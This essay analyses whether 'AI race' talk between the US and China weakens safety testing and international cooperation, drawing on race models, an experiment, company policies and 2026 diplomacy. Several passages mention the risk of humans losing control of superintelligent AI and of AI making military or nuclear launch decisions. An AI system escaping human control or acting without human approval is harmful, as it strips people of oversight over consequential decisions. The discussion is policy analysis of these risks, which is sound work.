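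If research is faster, dropping a two-month test makes the country safer, so Abiri's conclusion fails. His conclusion holds if the test is quick, which is a reason to spend money on examiners and computers so that reviews take days. The bottom row shows the situation in his title, where both countries give up their tests, neither gains any time, and each has to worry about the other's faulty models as well as its own.

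It is uncertain whether Beijing would respond like that. It dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft AI rules in 2023, which Reuters attributed to a wish to support the industry. But it kept the security assessments, and the Communist Party has reasons to control chatbots' output regardless of what Washington does.

The months in such a calculation can at least be measured, but the added risk is much harder to estimate. Abiri doesn't put a number on it, and neither did Trump when he said that reviewing models before release might get in the way of the American lead.

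## Does race talk lead developers to neglect safety?

Where no law sets how long companies must test a model, they decide for themselves, and the race narrative might affect their decision. The first full statement of the case against the narrative was *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh finished in November 2017, four months after China published its AI plan. They warned that both racing and talk of racing could lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely.

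*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. Talk alone could do damage if it changed how developers thought about precautions. Hagendorff (2019) cites the paper in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* when he warns that race rhetoric turns ethical considerations into "impediments". An actual race would be dangerous even if nobody talked about it, because each competitor would have a reason to spend less time on testing. Other dangers arise only if somebody wins. Mateusz worries that a decisive lead could concentrate power in a small ruling class, such as the American government and the companies that built the AI, and erode the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

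Critics often use evidence about one of these as if it supported the others. If companies neglect safety because they are competing for customers, they would do so even without talk of a race with China, and that talk might have very little effect.

Hagendorff doesn't show that race talk adds much to developers' neglect of safety. He writes that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions less likely, but he names no developer who dropped a precaution because of it. He also describes an experiment that is weak evidence against a large effect. McNamara and colleagues gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven ethical dilemmas from their line of work. Those who first saw a professional code of ethics did not answer significantly differently from those who didn't. If a page of moral advice has so little effect on developers, an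 article about China may not have much either. But years of race talk from an employer who also rewards early releases could influence them more than a page read once.

### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled how competition could make a careful team careless. They thank Ó hÉigeartaigh for helpful discussions, so their model and the 2018 critique come from the same small circle of researchers.

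In the model, each team has a certain skill at building AI and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how bad the team thinks the rival's victory would be. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

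Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.4. If the leader takes every precaution, its rival can either accept defeat and get 0.6, or lower its own safety to just under 0.8, finish first and expect nearly 0.8. The second option is better for the rival, so the leader has to lower its safety to stay in front, and the rival then considers going lower still.

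The leader's safety stops falling at 0.5. To win, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of success. If it accepts defeat, it has a 50% chance of a result it values at 0.6, which also comes to 0.3. The rival has nothing to gain by overtaking, so the leader wins, with a 50% chance of disaster.

More generally, if the leader's safety is s and its lead is d, the rival can expect s − d from overtaking and s(1 − e) from accepting defeat. These are equal when s = d/e, so the leader's safety is d/e whenever that is below 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 − d/e. Both teams would have been better off with full precautions, which would have given the leader an expected payoff of 1 and its rival 0.6, instead of 0.5 and 0.3.

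In the model, race talk can increase enmity between the teams. If speeches and advertisements persuade each team that the other's victory would be twice as bad as it had thought, the risk goes up even though neither team's skill has changed.

| Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (d/e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
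| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

Some people who spread alarm about China have seen this danger too. Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. The paper warns that officials in an AI race might follow the logic of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed worse.

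High enmity may be justified, though. If the Chinese government would use a decisive lead as Amodei fears, people who dread a Chinese victory are right to, and critics can't ask them to believe something false just to calm them. To blame the rhetoric, critics would have to show that it exaggerates how bad losing would be.

Race talk can also change how large people think the lead is. If a leader and its rival both believed the leader's advantage was 0.1 when it was really 0.2, the leader's safety would halve. Wang's letter to Trump, which stressed that Chinese models were no longer a year behind, encourages worry about a shrinking lead. So does Abiri's evidence that leads in AI don't last, though he offered it as a reason not to hurry.

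Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information adds to the danger. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and skill anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows even its own skill, their formulas give no risk at all, because the danger from cutting safety a little would outweigh the better chance of winning. The risk is about 33% if each team knows only its own skill, and about 42% if both teams know both skill levels. A leading team that can see its rival close behind has a reason to take chances. In AI, public rankings such as Chatbot Arena supply this information constantly.

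In the same example, when no team knows its skill, the risk also rises with the number of teams, from zero with two teams to 60% with five.

### How far to trust the model

The percentages don't measure anything in the real world, since nobody knows how to observe an enmity of 0.4. The model also has a single finish line, and only the winner's precautions count. If Kahl is right that AI competition has no finish line, a company that falls behind can try again next year and has less reason to gamble. Precautions always slow a team down in the model, whereas a real company may need some of them to sell its product, because customers may not pay for an AI that ignores instructions. The model also has no regulator, although both teams would benefit from one that made them take precautions.

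Other models disagree about whether the threat of a worse disaster would restrain a race. Armstrong and colleagues measure enmity relative to the harm of a disaster, so a worse disaster makes a rival's victory look less bad by comparison, and teams become more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite result with a model of when to deploy AGI. There, a worse catastrophe deters no one and leads competitors to deploy in more situations where they expect to lose by deploying.

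In the extreme case where a company is sure that its rival will deploy a dangerous AI anyway, holding back gives the company little protection from the catastrophe and means losing the prize. Frightening people about AI won't slow them down if they also believe that the other side can't be stopped. Advocates of racing say that China can't be stopped, so that claim may do more harm to safety than the claim that a Chinese victory would be terrible. The paper does find that well-designed legal liability could discourage unsafe deployment.

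### What 338 people did in a pretend race

*To regulate or not* (2019), which The Anh Han worked on, models a race between competitors who pay for safety and competitors who skip it. Those who skip it move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned a similar race into an online game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

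The 338 participants played in pairs, each running a company. In every round they chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units of the game's currency, but winners could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had always played Unsafe, and half that for one who had played Unsafe half the time.

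Fernández Domingos and Han expected players facing a 90% risk to play more safely than those facing a 60% risk, and expected players' attitudes to risk to predict their choices, but they found neither effect. They then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that players responded to each other. When two players were level and one had just played Safe, that player's odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

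Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, as the paper's title suggests, but the evidence for this is weaker. After a round in which both players had played Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with roughly 25% lower odds of playing Unsafe. This effect is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction.

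Patterns that researchers find after their predictions have failed need a second experiment to confirm them. This game also put only the player's own earnings at risk, while a real accident could hurt many other people. And everyone played under the same competitive rules and read the same story, so the experiment can't show what happens without competition or without race talk. A version that told half the players that their opponent was an enemy would come much closer. (The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in training the most powerful AI in 2023, gave Han money for this research.)

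Winners of the game generally played Unsafe more often than losers, which is unsurprising because Unsafe moves are faster. The same could be true of AI companies. If companies get ahead by cutting corners, the leader may be the least inclined to slow down for safety afterwards.

### Rivalry between companies

AI companies compete for customers, investors and a small number of talented researchers, whatever happens in China. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn study this kind of rivalry in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper. In their model, which doesn't depend on a foreign rival, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe if it arrives. Once the market is large enough, companies race even though reaching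 AGI has a negative expected value for them.

The best evidence about a real company's testing also concerns commercial pressure. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers were getting days to examine new models, down from months. Its sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That could be true, since automated tests can be much faster, but people who probe a model for unexpected dangers still need time to think of them.

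Later that month OpenAI revised its safety policy to say it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This is quite similar to how teams in the 2013 model push each other to lower safety standards, except that OpenAI attached conditions. The clause didn't mention China, and a careless American competitor could trigger it as well as a Chinese one.

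A company can also keep all its tests and lower the standard for passing them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that changed risk thresholds are weakening long-established safety engineering principles, under which many AI systems would count as unsafe. Lower standards make neglect hard to detect from outside, because a company could truthfully report that its model had met every requirement.

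There is also evidence on the other side. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published their first formal policies for dangerous models in 2023 and 2024, while talk of a race with China was getting louder. They might have done more without competition, but race talk didn't stop them from publishing these policies. Anthropic writes about the Chinese threat at greater length than most of its competitors, and it also held back Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could use it first. It is only one company, and it attracts customers and staff partly through its reputation for caution, but its behaviour is hard to reconcile with the idea that believing in the race simply makes developers careless.

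Talk of a race between countries probably affects companies more through government policy than through their engineers' attitudes. A law can stop competitors from undercutting each other on safety, because it slows them all down. The race argument makes such laws harder to pass, and it seems to have helped weaken even Trump's voluntary reviews. Companies then face the same commercial pressure with fewer government checks.

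### Rivalry between states

Rivalry between governments has dangers that rivalry between companies doesn't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, argues that if the United States races to build superintelligence, it could lose the race, start a war, or lose control of AI.

The first risk is that China might win the race, since at most one side can. The second is war, which could start in several ways. A weaker state that was losing ground might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, much as the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to automate part of that decision. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could both think they would win a war. If one of them saw its rival's AI improving itself very quickly, it might attack before the rival's advantage became permanent. Taiwan makes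 much of the world's supply of advanced chips, which adds to the existing danger of a war over the island.

Rendall and his co-authors doubt that either country would attack now, because both have nuclear weapons and their leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They note that such leaders are less likely to start a war over superintelligence, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it. Critics who succeed in frightening governments about AI could therefore reduce the risk of losing control while raising the risk of war.

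The third risk bears most directly on developers. A race would leave less time for making AI do what people intend, take money and staff away from that work, and make joint research between the two countries harder. It would also encourage secrecy, so outsiders would have fewer chances to notice mistakes. Even if most developers behaved responsibly, they would disagree about what was safe, and the least cautious could go ahead and decide the outcome for everyone.

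Most of this is reasoning about incentives, and because it rests partly on the 2013 model, it doesn't independently confirm that model. Two of the three researchers also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, which defines racing to include a willingness to give up some safety for a competitive advantage. Racing then harms safety by definition, and the claim that still needs evidence is that a particular government or company is racing. The triple-risk paper says that China doesn't yet seem to be racing, and that the US hasn't consistently behaved as if it were, since it keeps loosening its export controls.

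The political scientist Sarah Kreps sees the danger elsewhere, in the ambiguous period before AGI, when governments can't tell how powerful their rivals are. In her contribution to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she argues that faster development of AGI could make the world more stable by shortening the time in which governments could misjudge each other. But this helps only if developers know how to control AGI when they reach it, and a faster programme gives them less time to learn how.

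### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner uses safety as an argument for being well ahead. He writes that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because a country with such a lead can "cash in" part of it and spend the time on making superintelligence safe. A country with a rival right behind it can't spare that time.

The 2013 model partly supports him. At an enmity of 0.8, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 75% to 50%, and a lead of 0.8 would remove it. The model also suggests that it matters how a country gets its lead. Export controls could lengthen the American lead without anyone in the US skipping a test, whereas a country that gains its lead by skipping tests has already given up some of the safety the lead was supposed to provide. But if the controls also doubled the enmity between the two sides, doubling the lead would not change the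 risk.

Rendall and his co-authors reply that China might attack before the US could use its lead, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home. They also question whether an American government would want to use its lead to work on safety. As evidence, they cite the Trump administration's declared aim of "global AI dominance" and a mass dismissal of recently hired federal staff in early 2025, which affected people working on AI safety.

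Companies have sometimes used a lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hopes. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when it was well ahead of most competitors, and spent about six months making it safer before releasing it the following March. In between, it launched ChatGPT, and Google and others rushed to release their own chatbots. By the time of the Financial Times report in 2025, OpenAI's lead was smaller and its tests were shorter. The model predicts this, although OpenAI was also releasing models more often by then, and some were smaller updates that needed less testing.

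Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview is the better example, because the delay clearly helped defenders. But Anthropic gave up only some sales and could go on building its next model. Aschenbrenner would have a company make a greater sacrifice by moving people and computing power from improving AI to controlling it just when AI is improving fastest. No company has yet had to make that choice with a rival a few months behind.

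A leader can also help without slowing down if it shares its safety discoveries. The triple-risk paper cites the United States telling the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Nobody benefits when a rival loses control of its weapons, and the same should be true of superintelligence. But some methods for controlling AI might also make it more useful, and a government determined to win would hesitate to share those.

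People who argue that a lead buys time also tend to treat a country's lead as if it belonged to its companies. A two-year lead over China wouldn't give OpenAI time to slow down if Google were a week behind. According to Wang, Chinese models were more than a year behind in 2023, which was at least half of the two-year lead Aschenbrenner wanted. American companies still sped up that year, because their closest competitors were each other.

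The US could use a national lead for safety only if a law or an agreement slowed all its leading companies at once, which is roughly what some of their heads asked for in September 2026. Amodei's position is consistent in this respect, since he wants both a longer lead and compulsory tests that would use some of it. Sacks worries that overregulation could waste the lead. If officials see all time spent on testing as wasted, a longer lead won't make AI any safer.

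## Has race talk damaged international cooperation, and what do critics propose instead?

A US law can slow every American developer at once, but slowing Chinese developers too would take an international agreement. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that the winner-takes-all version of the race "hamstrings prospects for global cooperation on AI". This claim is hard to test because two governments that distrust each other would struggle to cooperate even if nobody used the word "race". Testing it would require judging whether each lost opportunity would have survived if officials had described the same rivalry more calmly.

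### How could talk cause a race?

Critics rely on two mechanisms and often run them together. One is the security dilemma, which might work like this with chips:

1. American officials fear Chinese military AI, so they stop sales of the best chips to China.
2. Officials in Beijing can't tell whether Washington wants to protect itself or to keep China weak. They plan for the worse possibility and pay for a chip industry of their own.
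3. Officials in Washington see a rival preparing to manage without American suppliers, and suspect that it expects a conflict.
4. They tighten the controls, which confirms the suspicions in Beijing.

A security dilemma can arise even if neither side wants domination or says anything false. (The real history is messier, since Beijing was subsidising chips years before the 2022 export controls.) The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking has the advantage and when offensive weapons look the same as defensive ones. AI fits the second condition well, because a model that finds security flaws can help to repair or exploit them. Race talk matters because each side has to guess the other's intentions, and a government that announces a race for "global dominance" gives the other side more reason for alarm.

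The other mechanism is the self-fulfilling prophecy. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term in 1948, illustrated it with a bank run. A false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail leads its customers to withdraw their money, which makes it fail. In the AI version, American officials wrongly believe that China is racing to AGI and start racing themselves. China's leaders, who had other plans, then decide that they can't let the United States reach AGI alone. According to He and Heeks, the worst outcome critics fear is that talk of a cold war leads to an actual war.

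A self-fulfilling prophecy starts from a false belief, while a security dilemma can arise from uncertainty alone. Better information about China would therefore do a lot of good if the prophecy is the main problem, but less if the dilemma is, because neither government can prove what it will want in ten years. Both mechanisms also depend on each side being willing to settle for safety. If Amodei and Aschenbrenner are right about what the Chinese government would do with a decisive lead, reassuring that government would mainly help it catch up.

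There is some sign that the race story is becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chinese founders now talk about AGI, and a leading Party journal has warned about an intelligence explosion, after years in which Americans insisted that China was racing. But ChatGPT's success is an obvious rival explanation, because it gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to build something similar, regardless of what American politicians said about China.

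### Beijing has its own use for security talk

He and Heeks report Jinghan Zeng's finding that Beijing securitises AI to mobilise its own officials, firms and public, which suggests that Americans are not the only source of the trouble. The Chinese state is less centralised than it looks from outside. Beijing sets targets, but provinces, cities and companies do much of the spending, and a provincial official has dozens of targets to meet. When Beijing calls AI a matter of national security, officials know which target to take seriously, and companies know where to expect contracts and cheap loans.

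The sponsor here is also self-interested, but it is a government that wants its own officials to do as they are told. A critic who explains race talk entirely by Silicon Valley's profits can't explain this part of it.

He and Heeks also report that Chinese security talk partly derives from American security talk, so that each feeds the other. That is plausible, but Zeng's finding limits how much it can explain. If Beijing talks about security to get a distant city to build a data centre, it has a reason to continue after Washington changes its vocabulary. The survey doesn't estimate how much of the Chinese talk is a response to the United States and how much has domestic causes, yet whether calmer language in Washington would calm Beijing depends heavily on that split.

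For foreign audiences, Chinese officials take the opposite line. They have called talk of a new cold war an "attack and smear" campaign by political forces in the US, and they accuse Washington of a "cold war mentality" when it restricts chips. He and Heeks think these statements probably made the cold war idea more popular. That seems right, since denying the idea repeats the phrase.

### Closed doors

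The most concrete examples involve institutions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point out that the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, has no Chinese member. This is a loss because the institutes compare testing methods, and a badly tested Chinese model can harm Americans as easily as a badly tested American one.

However, China's exclusion from the network can be explained at first without race talk. The network first met in November 2024, and China had no equivalent body until its AI Safety and Development Association launched in Paris the following February. Most of the founding members were also American allies long used to sharing sensitive information, and a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon is sensitive. The continued exclusion is harder to excuse, because China now has a counterpart that has offered to cooperate.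 Yet loud race talk evidently didn't stop China from signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks alongside the US in November 2023, a year after the export controls.

The second example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, so American companies need a licence to supply it with controlled technology. A year earlier, the academy had helped host a meeting where Chinese and Western scientists discussed which abilities no AI should have. The listing hurt one of the organisations best placed to continue such discussions. It doesn't forbid conversation, and the rules exempt published research, but cautious university lawyers may well advise against contact with the academy.

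The department gave military reasons for listing the academy. If officials believed those reasons, the underlying rivalry caused the listing, and they would have listed the academy even without race talk. Race talk could still have contributed by making a weak accusation easier to believe. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also cite American experts who think export controls in general have made it harder to work with China on governance. That difficulty comes from the controls themselves, so describing them differently wouldn't remove it.

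The reaction in Shanghai to Trump's AI Action Plan is a better test of the effect of wording. The plan, which opens by describing a race for dominance, came out on 23 July 2025, three days before the World AI Conference began there. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang announced a Chinese plan for AI governance that called for "global solidarity", and he warned, without naming the United States, that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Chinese officials can't have drafted an international plan in three days, so the American document didn't cause it. But the American wording made the Chinese plan look generous by comparison, which probably mattered most to governments that hadn't chosen a side.

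The two plans also differed on substance. The American one objected to Chinese models that censor themselves on political topics and to Chinese companies' influence over international standards for facial recognition. These disagreements about what AI should be allowed to do would remain even if the tone changed.

The clearest effect of race talk on cooperation comes from verbal attacks. In 2026 opponents attacked Senator Bernie Sanders over a panel on AI with Chinese scientists. The panel transferred no chips, so it is hard to see a security objection beyond the idea that talking to the other side is disloyal. Attacks like these make such conversations politically riskier. They probably don't deter Sanders, who has faced opposition for decades, but a newer member of Congress with a small majority might decide that such a panel isn't worth the trouble. Nobody can count the meetings that never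 took place, so this effect is plausible but unmeasured. Race talk also didn't stop the Trump administration, which was arranging its own talks with Beijing that year.

### Suspicion of Chinese scientists

Critics worry about the effects on scientists of Chinese descent as well as on governments. Their main evidence is the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that began in 2018 and whose targets included university researchers. Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. They found "general feelings of fear and anxiety" (quoted in He and Heeks) that led people to consider leaving the country or to stop applying for federal grants. Scientists who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer the survey, which would exaggerate the result. But Xie and colleagues also used the addresses on scientific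 papers to track where researchers worked, and found a steady rise in moves from the US back to China.

This is good evidence of harm, including to the US's own chances in a race, since the country is short of talented researchers. It is weaker evidence against the AI race narrative, because the programme covered all kinds of research. One of its best-known targets, Gang Chen of MIT, is a mechanical engineer who studies heat, and prosecutors dropped the charges against him in January 2022. The Justice Department ended the programme a month later, even though talk of an AI race was growing. Fear of Chinese espionage drove the programme, and some of that fear was justified. The US also had reasons to worry about research with both civilian and military uses, because China's policy of civil-military fusion was designed to move technology between the two.

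As He and Heeks summarise it, Kerry McInerney, who studies race and technology at Cambridge, argues that arms-race rhetoric draws on "techno-Orientalism", a habit of imagining Asia as technologically advanced but alien and threatening. China then appears as a different kind of civilisation rather than as a government with particular policies. McInerney compares this with American fears of Japan in the 1980s, when anti-Asian violence increased. In Detroit in 1982, a Chrysler supervisor and his stepson beat to death Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman, apparently blaming him for jobs lost to Japanese cars.

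The comparison with Japan supports McInerney's view that the imagery doesn't depend on a military threat. Japan was an American ally with no nuclear weapons and no designs on American territory, so military rivalry can't explain the hostility toward it. But the two countries were real commercial rivals, and an analysis of images can't show how much of the suspicion comes from the images. The comparison also suggests that officials could check whether a warning is about what the Chinese army is doing, which can be true or false, or about "the Chinese" in general, which invites people to suspect their colleagues.

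### The talks between Trump and Xi

The US and China did more official business on AI in 2026 than ever before, despite heavy race talk that year. This suggests that race talk does not prevent cooperation.

At a summit in Beijing in May, the United States and China agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. Former American officials cited in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) believe such talks would show Washington how far China had got and where it was vulnerable. The first meeting took place in September as part of the regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first in that setting, but officials from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, under Biden.

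Xi then visited Washington, and the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

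*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes a visit with more ceremony than substance. Besides the AI channel, the visit produced an agreement on coal and two pandas for an American zoo. None of the agreements limits what either country may build.

The day after Xi's visit, Trump rejected cooperation with China on AI on the grounds that the US was leading, and compared fears about AI to what he called the "hoaxes" of global warming and Russian interference (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* has the full remarks). In early October he again turned down calls to work with China on safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

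The race narrative was the reason the president gave for refusing in September, but it may not have been the cause of these refusals. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax has no motive for joint safety work with any country. In October, however, he announced along with his refusal a voluntary accord on AI concerns, signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies. He was willing to do something about safety at home but not with China, which suggests that the rivalry influenced him apart from his doubts about the danger. The effect of the rivalry can't be separated from the effect of the story about it, because he is both a party to the rivalry and one of the main people telling the story.

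Trump's position left him fairly isolated. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts his call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the attitude of other leaders, including Xi. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump did acknowledge that the risks needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi gave up little by taking his position, because a country with fewer chips would gain from almost any rule that slowed the leader, and calling for human control commits nobody to anything specific.

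The most substantial result of that meeting was the agreement on military decisions, which Scott Bessent described in two ways on the same day. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second, narrower version would leave a lot of room for drones to choose their own targets in small operations. Either version goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

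Bessent insisted that competition had "nothing to do with" this agreement. The timing partly supports him, because the Commerce Department restricted China's access to chips again on Monday of that week and the leaders still reached their agreement on Thursday. This is strong evidence against the claim that race policies make cooperation impossible. It is compatible with the weaker claim that such policies limit cooperation to subjects where neither side has to give up an advantage.

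### How Beijing read Amodei's proposal

In his September essay, Amodei asked the industry to slow down and Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China. Two days later, China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ...". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, points out that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as White House policy. The White House rejected the slowdown.

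The state-run newspaper that carried the ministry's remarks also quoted three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who writes on telecoms policy, said that Amodei accepted that slowing AI would eventually need China's cooperation, yet wanted to use restrictions to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI in Shenzhen, said that if people believe AI will decide which countries are safe and what becomes of civilisation, they stop seeing its makers as normal businesses and see them as "strategic infrastructure" instead.

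Liu's remark is close to a textbook description of securitisation, and it explains the ministry's odd reaction. If Anthropic is an instrument of American power, its chief executive's essay is a kind of policy. American companies have spent years telling Washington that they are essential to national security, so it is unsurprising that Beijing believes them.

Rhetoric seems to have done some damage here, because it made a proposal to slow down look like a trap. But most of the Chinese complaint was about chips. Even if Amodei had asked for the same restrictions in the mildest language, the ministry would still have objected, since the restrictions would do the same harm to Chinese companies. Xiang's charge of inconsistency is also weaker than it sounds. Amodei thinks a lead would persuade China to negotiate, so he can consistently want to hold China back now and cooperate with it later, though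 the plan may be unwise. The quarrel did no visible harm to diplomacy, since Xi agreed to further talks in Washington less than two weeks later.

### What would replace the race?

In *It Is Time to Move Beyond the 'AI Race' Narrative* (2021), Kimberly Houser and Anjanette Raymond made an early proposal to replace racing with public investment and international cooperation. Investment alone does little to set their proposal apart from racing, because Eric Schmidt's commission also asked for more public money that year, in order to win. The two proposals differ in what the money is for. A government that invests to stay ahead of China will favour weapons and the largest models, and He and Heeks report complaints that arms-race talk has reduced federal support for non-military uses of AI.

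In *Ending the AI Race* (2025), the law professor Tiffany Li offers "regulatory collaboration" as an alternative to the race story. Governments would see rules as something to develop together, not as a handicap that each accepts at its own risk. Aviation shows that this can work between rivals. The US and China signed an agreement on aviation safety in 2005, and their regulators cooperate on certifying aircraft even though both countries want to sell them. But the precedent is limited because no government wants its airliners to crash, whereas governments want AI to do some of the most dangerous things it can do, such as breaking into foreign networks. Collaboration should be easiest on accidents and misuse by criminals, and hardest on capabilities that armies or spy agencies want to keep.

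A counter-narrative also has to persuade officials who sincerely believe in the race, and they won't give up that belief just because another story would have better effects. They would need evidence that the race story is wrong, so Li's proposal depends partly on the arguments about China's intentions.

Other critics, such as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, call rivalry between the US and China inevitable for now and want to keep it "within safe bounds". This is usually called managed competition, and by November 2026 the US Treasury said it was doing more or less that. In a speech reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the two countries would compete while working to reduce shared risks. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which is much of what China missed by being outside the network of safety institutes.

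So critics have won part of this argument, at least on paper, but the incident channel may not work in practice. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Existing hotlines can also go unanswered. When the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined the American defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart. A channel for AI incidents would be most useful at similar moments, when a government may be too angry or embarrassed to answer.

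He and Heeks would rather pay attention to everyone else. They describe countries that don't behave like members of either team:

- The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024 that puts development first.
- The Association of Southeast Asian Nations announced an AI safety network in 2025, and seeks cooperation on AI with both Washington and Beijing.
- South Korea's presidential adviser on AI wants a "sovereign AI" built on the country's own chips, data and models, and hopes to sell the idea to other countries that are wary of both powers.

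Southeast Asian governments acted similarly over Huawei's 5G equipment. Their choices differed, mostly because of local costs and risks, and they avoided taking sides.

This is a useful correction to the two-team picture, but race thinking and self-interest exist in other countries too. European policy has its own "global AI race logic", according to He and Heeks. In South Korea, some companies complain that the state's plan for a national language model favours large technology firms, one of which used to employ the adviser. Smaller countries can't make the US and China slow down. They can set conditions for selling AI in their markets and write rules that others may later join, as European countries did in 2024 with the first binding international treaty on AI. Neither measure would stop laboratories in California or Hangzhou from training the models they choose.

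### Verification and strength

People who want the US to stay ahead object to all these proposals. They argue that an agreement is worth little unless each side can check that the other is keeping it, and that the US will get better terms if it negotiates from a position of strength.

How much checking an agreement needs depends on what a government would gain by cheating. A channel for reporting incidents needs hardly any, because a government that hides an accident gains little and risks a dangerous misunderstanding. Both sides therefore have a reason to use the channel honestly at least some of the time. The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, however, is nearly impossible to check, because a weapon that waits for an officer's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't. Even sincere compliance might mean little. In Iran, the Pentagon's Maven system helped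 planners choose a target about every 86 seconds, and an officer who approves targets at that speed can't consider each one carefully.

A limit on training the most powerful models falls somewhere between the two. Large data centres use hundreds of megawatts of electricity and are visible from space, and a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips, so inspectors could in principle count the chips. But they would also need to know what the chips were being used for, since the same machines can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Both countries would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors look closely enough to tell. Over time, better algorithms would make cheating harder to detect because it would require fewer chips.

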